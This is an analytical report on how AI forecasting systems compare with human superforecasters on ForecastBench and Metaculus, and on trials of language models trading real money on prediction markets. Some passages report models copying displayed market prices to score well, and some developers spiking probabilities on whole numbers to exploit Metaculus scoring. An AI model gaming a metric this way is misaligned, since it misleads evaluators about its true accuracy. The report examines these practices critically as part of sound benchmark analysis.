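*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the human forecasts used in every later comparison. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public forecast a set of 200 questions. Each person started with 20 of them, and the researchers scored each group's median forecast. The table gives the first Brier scores.

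| | Dataset questions | Market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.118 | 0.074 |
| Public's median | 0.153 | 0.089 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the displayed values | 0.138 | 0.107 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without them | 0.138 | 0.133 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate model overall. It already beat the public on dataset questions, but on market questions it did worse than the public even with the market price in its prompt. Some market questions were still open, so the researchers scored forecasts on those against the latest crowd forecast instead of an outcome.

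### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The AI systems of 2026 have answered none of the questions that the superforecasters answered, so the institute adjusts every score for difficulty. On market questions, it takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Suppose superforecasters score 0.08 on questions where the market scored 0.10, and an AI scores 0.06 on questions where the market scored 0.07. The AI has the better raw score, but the superforecasters rank higher because they beat the market by 0.02 and the AI beat it by only 0.01.

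Dataset questions have no market price. For these, the institute fits a statistical model in which

Brier score = forecaster's average error + question's difficulty + chance.

Models that took part in several rounds make it possible to compare forecasters who had no questions in common. If superforecasters beat model A by 0.02 on the 2024 questions, and model B beats model A by 0.03 on later ones, the method puts B ahead of the superforecasters by 0.01. This assumes that A has stayed equally good. If its knowledge has gone out of date, its errors make the later questions look harder than they are, which makes B look better than it is. To limit this, the institute leaves models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. But Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger warn in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that rankings become less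 certain as forecasters have fewer questions in common.

Adjusting the scores is still much better than not adjusting them. *The copier line* reports that in the institute's simulations, adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true ability, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. The small size of the human record is a bigger weakness. The overall score is the unweighted average of the market and dataset scores, so the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count as much as their 521 resolved dataset forecasts.

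### How AI caught up

In October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and expected parity in June 2026 on dataset questions and in November 2026 overall. The institute then opened the benchmark to outside teams, who could use search and any scaffold. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes the first two leaders. The AI company xAI gave web search and a programming tool to an early version of its Grok 4.20 model, ran it eight times and averaged the answers. Cassi, a forecasting company, built a longer pipeline that breaks a question into parts, runs a search for each and combines several models' forecasts.

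AI matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, a month earlier than extrapolated. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, up from one shortly before. That leaderboard scores only dataset questions and includes a system once at least 225 of its forecasts have resolved. Cassi's latest entry, dated 10 May, reached the main leaderboard after the standard 50-day wait and became the first named system to pass the superforecasters on market questions.

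On the overall score, the institute could not statistically distinguish Cassi's system from the superforecasters. Its test gave a p-value of 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for two xAI submissions and one from Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these results shows that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters. The superforecasters' median still ranked first in the table the institute posted with the announcement (reproduced in de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

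In August, Cassi's Brier Index on market questions was 76.6, against 75.6 for superforecasters, a lead well within the margin of error. The confidence intervals in *The copier line* imply a lead of 0.0047 Brier points with a standard error of about 0.012. Cassi's rise was also surprisingly fast. In April the best AI was about 0.002 worse than the market price, while Cassi's May entry was 0.022 better. Bastani and colleagues had measured progress on market questions at 0.015 a year, so some of that jump is probably luck.

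The 17 submissions on the preliminary leaderboard are not independent evidence. Three came from one company, Torchcast, and the institute compares all 17 with the same human score. If the superforecasters were unlucky in 2024, every AI system looks better by comparison. The rankings have also changed before. Good Judgment points out that four DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026, but three had fallen below them by mid-April. The institute, however, says its analysis shows that the early rankings are fairly stable.

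These results also cover only short-term forecasts. By mid-July, the dataset questions that Cassi's system answered on 10 May could have resolved only at the 7-day and 30-day deadlines.

### Why the data-heavy questions went first

A forecaster can answer many dataset questions well using only arithmetic. Suppose a country has four riots a month in ten months of the year and 16 in each of the other two. The monthly average is six, but only two months in 12 exceed it. Someone who assumes that a count is as likely to be above its average as below it would give a 50% chance of exceeding the average, for an expected Brier score of 0.25. Counting the months instead gives 17% and a better expected score of 0.14.

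Any superforecaster could do that calculation, but a typical set of 20 questions needed nearly 100 probabilities because each dataset question had eight deadlines. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from an Ethiopian government website to answer one question. De Neufville used to think that AI's weaker judgement would hold it back, but now suspects that people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long.

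The human standard was also easier to reach on dataset questions. Superforecasters answering market questions could start from the market price, which reflected many other people's work. On dataset questions, they saw only a number such as last month's riot count, and the benchmark scored the median forecast of about eight people.

Finally, the templates and databases are public, so developers can prepare for them. Good Judgment compares this to an open-book exam that the superforecasters had to take without the book. It adds that nobody would hire superforecasters to predict a city's temperature next month, because meteorological models do that. A statistician's model of each series would be a better benchmark for these questions than a panel of generalists. Beating the panel shows that AI can do routine quantitative forecasting cheaply across thousands of series, but a specialist's model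 might still do better on any one of them.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's main objection is that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from 2024. It also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although Good Judgment Project research found that teams do better. This is only partly right, because about halfway through the nine days Karger and colleagues let the superforecasters see one another's forecasts and discuss each question. But the superforecasters could not revise their answers as news arrived over the following months, and the average question had about half the 16 forecasters that Good Judgment assigns to a small client project.

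A team that can discuss and update its forecasts would probably beat the 2024 median, by an unknown margin. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026) provides some recent evidence. On the day before the election, the superforecasters' forecasts for 16 races scored 0.086, against 0.101 for Polymarket (lower is better). These scores assume a result in Alaska, where counting continued, but the superforecasters led either way. The races were far from independent, and the superforecasters were more confident than Polymarket about Democrats in several close states, who went on to win. Some of the lead may also come from Polymarket's prices being too close to 50%. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5, the rough correction for political prices, raises Polymarket's 74% in Ohio and 75% in Michigan to 83% and 84%, close to the superforecasters' 85% and 84%. The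 correction would not have helped in Iowa, where Polymarket gave the winner 43% and the superforecasters gave him 52%.

Another objection is that many market questions are really about data. One of the institute's own examples was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. If so, an AI could pass the superforecasters on market questions without being better at judging novel political situations, which are more like what Good Judgment's clients ask about. The benchmark also uses only yes-or-no questions, but most of those clients want probabilities for several outcomes or a range of values.

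The most damaging objection is that models can do well on market questions by copying the market prices they are shown, a problem Bastani and colleagues had already reported. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. It gave exactly the displayed price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. That was enough to make it the best model on market questions at the time, ahead of several newer ones. Copying may still be common. Among the 30 highest-ranked entries in August 2026, one anonymous system came within half a point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts. This could be a sign of copying, but a system could also reach the same number independently.

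Cassi's system openly uses the market price. If its forecast is far from the price, a language model reviews the difference and may change the forecast. This review improved an earlier version's score by nearly 0.01. But the system's May entry scored better than the price, which it could not have done by copying alone.

The institute itself acknowledges several of these weaknesses. It warns that the comparison with 2024 grows less reliable with time, that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlap so much that the evidence fits a tie better than an AI lead. On the central claim, the institute and Good Judgment therefore disagree less about the statistics than about whether a tie with this human sample should be called "parity".

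### Which forecasters beat the price?

In August 2026 the pseudonymous author Dominus published *The copier line*, which measures forecasters against the market instead of superforecasters. Dominus used the benchmark's public files, with 423,396 resolved market forecasts, and tested the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved questions. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

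The correction is necessary because, among 527 forecasters, some will look good by luck. About 90 entries were close enough to the market that their true advantage could have been zero. If none of them had an advantage, luck alone would make about two appear to beat the market price at the usual threshold. The only two that did were Cassi's May entry, by 0.022, and the superforecasters' median, by 0.017.

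Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters need no correction because other people had singled them out beforehand, and gives uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its human standard before anyone knew the outcomes, but less so for Cassi, which the institute chose because it had come top on largely the same questions. Luck usually accounts for part of the best score among many entries, so 0.004 overstates the evidence for Cassi.

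The 442 entries lost to the price on the day forecasts were due, although Dominus describes them as losing to the price they were given. The due-date price was ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843 on the 3,175 questions where both are known. Some entries may therefore have lost only because that price reflected ten more days of news. Many of the 527 entries are also the institute's own runs of ordinary models with basic prompts and no search, some of them years old. For both reasons, the count of 442 is weak evidence about the best AI forecasters.

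The table shows the main results for market questions on one scale, and its last column converts each index value back into a Brier score.

| Forecaster | Brier Index | Adjusted Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.250 |
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copier of the displayed price | 70.93 | 0.085 |
| Copier of the price on the due date | 72.26 | 0.077 |
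| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's May 2026 entry | 76.6 | 0.055 |

The institute ran the baseline models itself, and their figures are medians. The models did hardly better than answering 50% every time if they weren't shown the market price. When they were shown it, their changes made it less accurate on average. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no higher than a forecaster that copied the displayed price.

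The size of the gain from seeing the price is less certain than its direction. Vaticinus Research, whose staff also build forecasting systems, published a second analysis of the benchmark's files, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026). In its 46 matched pairs of runs from the 2024 round, seeing the price typically improved the Brier score by 0.033. The rise from 51.5 to 68.1 corresponds to an improvement of 0.133, four times as large. The two analyses cover different rounds and models, but that may not explain the whole difference.

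Vaticinus Research also measured whether a forecast contains information missing from the price. The researchers predicted outcomes from the price alone, then from the price and the forecast together, and recorded how much the fit improved. Across 25 rounds, the models' forecasts added about 0.001 on a logarithmic scale, which would raise the probability assigned to the actual outcome from 70% to 70.07%. Newer models did no better than older ones. Individual superforecasters added about 0.09, enough to raise 70% to 77%.

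The human figure comes from one round and only 56 market questions, and it may overstate how much the superforecasters added to the market price. The price in this analysis scored 0.131 on those questions, while *The copier line* gives a score of 0.100 for the price on the due date, on almost the same set. The 0.131 is probably the score of the older, displayed price. If so, some of what the superforecasters added was news from the intervening days, which a model without search could not have read. They still beat the newer price, but by less.

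Entries from outside teams, many with search, added 0.004 on average, but almost nothing when the best round is excluded. In the AIA Forecaster's tests, blending the forecasts of a system with search and the market could also improve on the market alone. These results suggest that finding evidence traders have missed helps more than using a larger model, but the benchmark has too little data to prove it.

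AI forecasters again have the most room to beat the market on uncertain questions. Across the 423,396 forecasts, entries did best relative to the market when the price was close to 50% and worst when it was near 0 or 100%, a difference of 0.035. Among the 90 entries that roughly matched or beat the market, the difference was only 0.013. Half of the benchmark's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so a real advantage on questions near 50% would improve an AI forecaster's average score only slightly.

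### A fresh round of human forecasts

The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, with updated dataset questions, and planned to add quantile questions. In these, forecasters give the value that has a stated chance of being exceeded, such as the 95th percentile of Apple's share-price change over a week. No results had appeared by early December. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), dated 19 November and written after conversations with people at the institute, still relied on the July announcement. Metaculus already uses fresh human forecasts, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that its summer tournament ended in a statistical tie.

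If superforecasters and AI systems answer the same questions, the comparison will no longer depend on a chain of older models, but it may still include too few market questions to settle who is better on them. The superforecasters' lead over the market price had a standard deviation of about 0.065 across questions. If the gap between them and an AI varies as much, a round with 90 market questions, as in 2024, could reliably detect only differences well above 0.014. Confirming a lead as small as Cassi's 0.0047 would take more than 750 market questions.

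## Live tournaments between bots and professional forecasters

ForecastBench compares today's AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Metaculus has people and AI forecasters, which it calls bots, answer the same new questions in the same weeks. Questions in its spring 2026 tournament included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March.

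Metaculus gives its ten Pros three days to forecast each question, and they can see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes, so they may have slightly fresher news than a Pro who doesn't update. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts, so they can't copy them, but they could still look up a market price on a similar question.

Metaculus picks a team of ten bots by ranking all the entrants on questions that the Pros did not answer. Picking them on the shared questions would have favoured bots that happened to be lucky on those. It then combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions and the average for numeric ones, and calculates a head-to-head score:

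100 × ln(bot team's probability for the actual outcome ÷ Pro team's probability for it).

A negative score means the Pros did better. On numeric questions, the formula compares how much probability each team placed around the actual value.

### From clear defeats to a near tie

The table's last column shows each average score converted to a probability. The summer interval is calculated from Wilson's reported p-value of 0.935.

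| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' typical probability when the Pros gave the outcome 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 59% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 69% |
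| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 70% |

The bots showed no clear progress during the first four tournaments. They then gained 19 points in less than a year, about four times the standard error of the change, so luck is a poor explanation. The two teams' forecasts also became more alike, with the standard deviation of the gap on individual questions falling from about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 to about 18 in spring 2026.

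The summer score is closer to zero than the spring one but less precise, so it is weaker evidence that the teams are equal. Pooling the two gives a score of about −1, with an interval from −4 to 2. If the Pros are still ahead, their lead is probably no larger than the difference between forecasting 70% and 67%. Finding out whether a lead of 1.25 points is real would take about 1,650 questions, or 17 tournaments the size of the spring one.

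The Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but the average scores were nearly equal because many of the bots' wins were larger. One possible reason is that the Pros made more extreme forecasts. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 97% while another says 90%. Compared with the second forecaster, the first scores about 7 points more nine times out of ten but 120 points less the other time, and so has a worse average.

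Metaculus (2026) notes that its Pros use language models too, so these contests compare bots with AI-assisted people. It cites a study of 991 people in which an AI assistant improved accuracy by 24% to 28%. The questions are short-term, since all those in the spring tournament resolved by the end of May.

### Are bots better with numbers?

In spring 2026, the bots beat the Pros on numeric questions and lost to them on the other two kinds. The standard errors in the table are rough because they assume that scores vary by the same amount on every kind of question.

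| Kind of question | Number | Score, spring 2026 | Rough standard error | Score, second quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 63 | −2.51 | 2.3 | −14.8 |
| Multiple choice | 9 | −5.02 | 6.1 | −32.9 |
| Numeric | 21 | +3.47 | 4.0 | −23.2 |

The bots' lead on numeric questions fits the idea that AI takes the lead first on data-heavy questions, as it did on ForecastBench, but it is very weak evidence. The lead is smaller than its standard error, and Metaculus itself gives these results little credence. Less than a year earlier, the bots had trailed by more on numeric questions than on yes-or-no ones. The 21 questions also leave out six other numeric ones. The overall average implies that the teams were nearly level on those six.

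Part of any lead bots have on numeric questions could come from how forecasters enter their answers. People shape a probability curve by clicking on a screen, while bots can submit a curve of any shape. Some developers exploited this on questions whose answers had to be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. Their bots put all the probability in narrow spikes at the whole numbers, which raised their scores without making them any better at predicting the number. When Metaculus finds such questions, it now converts them to a format that removes the advantage.

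### Why ten good bots beat 274

In summer, the ten-bot team nearly tied with the Pros, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at about 50.

A simple model shows why adding bots can hurt. If each bot's forecasts have a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two bots have a correlation of ρ, then the average forecast of *n* bots has an expected squared error of

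σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

Adding bots shrinks only the second term, because the first is the error that all the bots share. The table uses invented error sizes to compare ten good bots with 274 bots that are worse on average.

| Team | Typical error of each bot | Typical error of the average, if errors are unrelated | Typical error of the average, if their correlation is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten good bots | 15 points | 4.7 points | 12.0 points |
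| All 274 bots | 20 points | 1.2 points | 15.5 points |

The bots must share much of their error, because their team was larger and still lost badly. If their mistakes were unrelated, the team would have won easily despite its weaker members. The shared error is unsurprising, since the bots run on a handful of models trained on similar text, and many search the same news. Metaculus ran 65 of the spring bots itself, all with the same prompt.

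Running more copies of an AI forecaster therefore stops helping quite soon. Adding a different model or source of information helps more than adding another good bot that makes the same mistakes. For this reason, the developer of nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source entry in spring, combined xAI's Grok with other leading models.

### What scaffolds add

Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding improves a bot's forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In the fall 2025 tournament, the five best bots beat a simple bot running the same model by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. New models had been improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the advantage equals about 6 to 12 months of progress. The estimate may be too high, because the five best of 134 bots probably owed part of their lead to luck. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters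 Are Here* reports that several people in the field thought the estimate had become too low by July 2026 because scaffolds had improved.

Scaffolds used to matter much less. Wilson and Bash report that in early 2025, one of Metaculus's own template bots, running OpenAI's o1, beat all 44 other entrants. The best simple bot came second of 96 in the next tournament, 14th of 134 in fall 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus thinks models have become better at using scaffolds. But newer models may explain some of the spring 2026 result, since the best simple bot ran GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten best outside developers who answered a survey used GPT-5.4.

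GreeneiBot2 won the spring bot tournament with a scaffold that, according to its developer, runs several research services in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question, builds a full probability curve for numeric answers and combines the results of repeated runs. More reasoning by the model itself can help as much as such additions. Metaculus tested eight models at two levels of reasoning effort, and all eight did better at the higher level. GPT-5.1's score rose from 4.6 to 11.3.

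It is harder to say which parts of a scaffold matter. Prize winners in fall 2025 made about 28 calls to a model for each question, compared with seven for other entrants, but the extra calls may not be why they won, because better developers may do more of everything. A survey after the spring tournament tested 33 features of bots' designs. Four were significant at the usual threshold, and chance alone would produce one or two. None were significant after correcting for the number of tests.

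Avoiding blunders may improve a bot's score more than a clever design does. One developer's bot lost 80 points on one question because of a units error, and about 150 by missing ten questions. Other bots treated open questions as settled and gave nearly certain answers.

Good scaffolds are also easy to build. Seven of the ten best bots in spring came from hobbyists or students, and in fall 2025 the time developers spent on a bot had almost no relationship with its score. A company that relies on its scaffold for an edge over other AI forecasters should expect competitors to catch up quickly.

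Metaculus projects from a straight-line trend that simple bots will overtake the Pros around June 2027. If scaffolds put the best bots nine months ahead of simple ones, the best bots should have matched the Pros around September 2026, which is roughly consistent with the summer tournament's results.

### The Metaculus Cup

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, though bots cannot win prizes. Each season has about 50 questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, and their results show why the number of entrants can be misleading.

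| Season | Simple bot's rank among all entrants | Rank among people who answered over three-quarters of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

In spring 2026, the simple bot finished in the top 3% of all entrants but in the bottom half of those who took part regularly. Most people answer too few questions to collect many points, so beating them shows little more than that the bot kept answering questions.

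The best bots have done much better. A bot from the AI forecasting company Mantic came fourth in fall 2025, and one from Preseen came third in spring 2026, behind two people. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%. By 20 August, with the contest still running, a bot called laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville. Laertes had 661 points and the leading person, Ben Shindel, had 621, a gap small enough that one error like the units mistake would have been enough to reverse their order.

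Luck strongly affects contests this short. The uncertainty in the spring bots' scores implies that, over 50 questions, luck typically moves a forecaster's average score per question by just over five points. Among 50 equally good forecasters, the luckiest would finish about 12 points above the average, and if half of them were bots, a bot would win half the time. In the spring tournament, fewer than five points separated the best Pro from the highest-ranked bot.

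Repeated success is better evidence of skill than one high finish. Astral Codex Ten found that two people and two bots from the top ten in spring were in the top ten again partway through the summer. If places among 50 regular entrants were random, we would expect about two of the ten to repeat, so four suggests some lasting skill, though luck could still explain much of the result. One of Preseen's bots, Preseen-Chestnut, had fallen to 40th by then.

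### Individuals and their median

A bot can beat nearly every person in a contest and still be less accurate than the median of all their forecasts. Metaculus says its community prediction has ranked among the top ten forecasters on the site over every two-year period since 2016. Few individuals can match that, because a median does not depend on one person's luck or blind spots. By May 2026, leading models with a simple prompt were approaching the community prediction's accuracy but had not reached it.

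Comparing individual Pros and bots gives a different result from comparing the teams. In spring 2026, the two teams were nearly level, but nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot. In summer, four Pros ranked above every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

Some of the Pros' individual lead probably comes from working together, because each could read the other nine Pros' forecasts before settling on a number. Combining the Pros' forecasts afterwards should therefore improve accuracy less than combining forecasts from bots that worked separately.

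The ranking also depends on how many questions a bot answers, because Metaculus adds up points. Preseen-Chestnut ranked 15th in spring after answering 71 of the 99 questions, but its average score would have put it fifth. That average is less certain, with an interval from 11 to 35 points, and the questions it missed may have been harder or easier than the rest.

The fall 2026 Cup, which runs until 1 January 2027, includes a contest between the community prediction and one guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras. Putting a bot in his place would be more informative than ranking it among hundreds of people.

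### Market Pulse

Bots had their clearest win over people in Market Pulse, a Metaculus contest about finance. Preseen's bot came first, and the people it beat included one of the two who had stayed in the Cup's top ten from spring into summer. Unlike the main bot tournament, Market Pulse requires forecasters to keep updating their answers while a question is open, and many questions require a set of related numbers. Both requirements suit a program that can rerun its analysis at any hour.

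The result fits the expectation that AI will pull ahead first on data-heavy and fast-moving questions, but it comes from one contest, and some of the margin may be luck. Astral Codex Ten guesses, on slight evidence, that the top bots are a little better than the top human forecasters on finance questions and a little worse on everything else.

Beating every entrant in Market Pulse is still easier than beating the financial markets. Share option prices, for example, imply a range of likely future share prices. A bot that converted option prices into a new forecast whenever they moved could outscore people who updated once a week, even if the bot knew nothing that traders didn't.

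## Trading with real money: profits, losses and speed

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model saw the current prices and its own holdings, could search the web, and decided what to buy or sell. From 9 February, the models also traded with real money on Polymarket.

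| Model | Kalshi return, 57 days | Settled Kalshi bets won | Polymarket return, four weeks | Polymarket trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 30.9% | −0.1% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20 (early version) | −20.0% | 51.9% | −1.9% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 48.0% | −0.4% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 41.0% | −2.7% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 28.8% | −1.8% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0% | 0 |

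The choice of markets probably explains part of the Kalshi losses. The models could trade only 29 series of markets that the researchers had picked, and 71% to 97% of each model's settled bets were on the weather. In Crosier's study, Kalshi's temperature prices were mostly more accurate than the best public forecast, so a model that relied on that forecast was usually less accurate than the price.

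On Polymarket, where the models could search the whole exchange, they lost only 1.1% on average. This is weak evidence that choosing their own markets helped, because they also traded about a third as often per day as on Kalshi, and one never traded. An account that holds mostly cash loses little, however bad its forecasts are. The gap between the two exchanges is also smaller than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They report an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi for the same four weeks, but their table implies that the six accounts together lost only about 12% over the last 23 days.

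Trading costs could account for much of the rest. Kalshi's spreads were often two to five cents, and the models sold most of their positions before the markets settled. A model that buys at 50 cents and sells at 48 loses 4% of its stake even if the odds never change. A model that traded $60,000 of contracts this way over the 57 days, reusing its money about six times, would lose $2,400, the average loss in the experiment.

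Bet sizes mattered too. The models could put up to 15% of an account into one market, but several bets on the weather can lose together. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February. Five days later, it lost 9% in one session when several related bets settled against it, and it finished down 20%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy mattered most. The table supports this only loosely, since GLM-4.7 lost the least but won fewer than a third of its settled bets. But the share of bets won is a poor measure of accuracy, because a trader who buys contracts at 20 cents needs to win only a little more than one in five to profit.

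The results provide little evidence about today's AI forecasters, because developers have since replaced all six models, and those models had one standard prompt and basic tools instead of a good scaffold. Zhang and colleagues also tried four newer models, but only for three days and with simulated money.

### From a forecast to a bet

Turning a good forecast into a profit also takes a rule for how much to bet. Suppose an event's true chance is *t*, the price is *q* and the forecast is *p*. One simple rule is to buy *p* − *q* contracts, or sell them if the forecast is below the price. Before costs, the average profit is

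(*p* − *q*)(*t* − *q*) = ½[(*q* − *t*)² − (*p* − *t*)² + (*p* − *q*)²].

The first two terms on the right give the forecaster's lead over the market in expected Brier score, and the third is the squared difference between their probabilities. A forecaster who is more accurate than the market therefore makes money with this rule. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version that also subtracts the cost of moving the price.

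A forecaster who is less accurate than the market can still profit if their Brier score is worse than the market's by less than the average squared difference between their forecasts and the market price. Blending a forecast with the price improves on the price under the same condition. By that test, the AIA Forecaster would have made money before costs on its 1,610 past market questions, while the models in *ForecastGym* would have roughly broken even over all forecast points and lost money at the last one.

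Other betting rules can ruin a good forecaster. The Kelly rule chooses the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, assuming the forecast is exactly right. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, a contract costs 50 cents, the true chance is 60% and the forecaster says 90%. Buying the contract is a good bet, but the Kelly rule would have this forecaster stake 80% of the bankroll, when the right stake given the true chance is 20%. A forecaster who kept betting this way would typically lose about a quarter of their remaining money on each bet.

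Gu and colleagues compared betting rules on 94,453 archived forecasts by 18 models, assuming that trades did not move prices. When stakes were proportional to the gap between the forecast and the market price, Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts returned 39%, Claude Fable 5's 29% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 27%. Under the full Kelly rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 lost everything. GPT-5.6 Sol made more than 1,200%, but the uncertainty range was too wide for that figure to be informative.

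All three models had better Brier scores than the market, by 0.003 to 0.008. Each lead is statistically significant by itself, but these are among the best results from many models and prompts, so they may be partly due to luck. One version of GPT-5.5 scored slightly worse than the market but still returned 17%, which is possible under the formula.

Betting more when a forecast is further from the market price also increases a bad forecaster's losses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, replayed 58 trades that their agent had proposed on Polymarket. Betting $10 on each trade lost 10.7%, while dividing the same total in proportion to the gap between forecast and price lost 55.5%. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than always answering 50%. A stricter rule that dropped doubtful trades and bet a quarter of the Kelly amount gained 15.9%, but on only 42 trades.

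### Later trials

In April and May 2026, Gu and colleagues gave a Gemini 3 agent $200 to trade on Kalshi. After 26 days and 236 orders, it was up 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the gain would have been 24%. This shows that their betting rule can make money after real spreads and fees, but a few lucky bets could produce the same result, and a $200 account is too small to move most prices. One of the researchers works for Kalshi's research arm. Wang and colleagues' agent also earned $53.92 in live trading over 20 predictions, which is even weaker evidence.

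AI agents showed no edge in much larger trials in other markets. *DX Terminal Pro* ran 3,505 agents for three weeks in early 2026, each trading cryptocurrency that belonged to its user. A successor ran from June to August, mostly with simulated money. According to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), neither group showed any ability to predict whether prices would rise or fall, and the second lost money. The agents followed their users' settings and strategies, so the results partly reflect the users' choices.

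Skill is also hard to measure in share trading, because a trader who holds more shares looks skilful whenever the market rises. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a simple rule that followed price trends made more than every language-model agent. Some agents beat an index fund, but a year of trading was too short to tell most of the models apart.

A return well above the market may not come from a language model. Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside the Trading Loop* that their system's simulated account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while an American index fund gained 14.4%. But the account was running on fixed backup rules instead of the language models' analysis, and it had a larger fall than the fund during that period.

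### Could $2 million be luck?

The founders of AI forecasting companies report very different results. One told Astral Codex Ten that his company, Preseen, had used AI to turn $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another, from FutureSearch, said its portfolio was beating the stock market by 25%. That portfolio was market-neutral, meaning that general market movements largely cancelled out. Astral Codex Ten accepts both claims, but both companies benefit from being believed.

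The Kalshi claim implies turning $35 into $2 million, which multiplies the money by about 57,143. If every price were fair, the average result of any betting strategy would be $35. If the chance of reaching $2 million were higher than 1 in 57,143, those wins alone would raise the average above $35. So without an edge, the chance is at most 1 in 57,143, and fees make it lower.

That is very unlikely for one trader chosen in advance, but Kalshi has many traders. A million accounts could produce up to about 17 such winners by luck. Built In's *What Is Kalshi?* cites an estimate of 5.1 million users, which would raise that limit to about 89. The true number would be far smaller, because the limit assumes that everyone starts with $35 and takes huge risks to reach $2 million. At 50 cents a contract, each would have to stake everything and win 16 times in a row.

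We would therefore learn much more from the pattern of bets than from the final balance. Suppose a trader makes 2,000 independent even-money bets, each with 5% of the bankroll. The chance of finishing with $2 million without an edge is roughly one in a billion, so luck would no longer be a plausible explanation, even among millions of accounts. A trader with an edge would need to win only about 57% of the bets to reach that amount.

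Audited records could distinguish between these two cases. They would need to cover every account the company opened, including any that failed, with all deposits, withdrawals and fees. They should also show how much of the profit came from the largest few bets, and what the AI's forecasts were when it placed them. Without these details, we couldn't rule out that the profit came from posting offers and collecting the spread, or from people overruling the AI.

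Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain, so outsiders can check some claims about it. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) reconstructs the trades of individual Polymarket wallets to study whether their profits last. But the public record can mislead. Gebele and colleagues excluded three addresses that had apparently made $381,748 in seven minutes, because the trades looked more like coordinated transfers than real arbitrage.

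Preseen's account is more believable than the same account from an unknown trader, because its bots also came first in Market Pulse and third in the spring Metaculus Cup, neither of which it ran. Skill therefore seems the better explanation, though it is unknown how much of the money came from forecasting.

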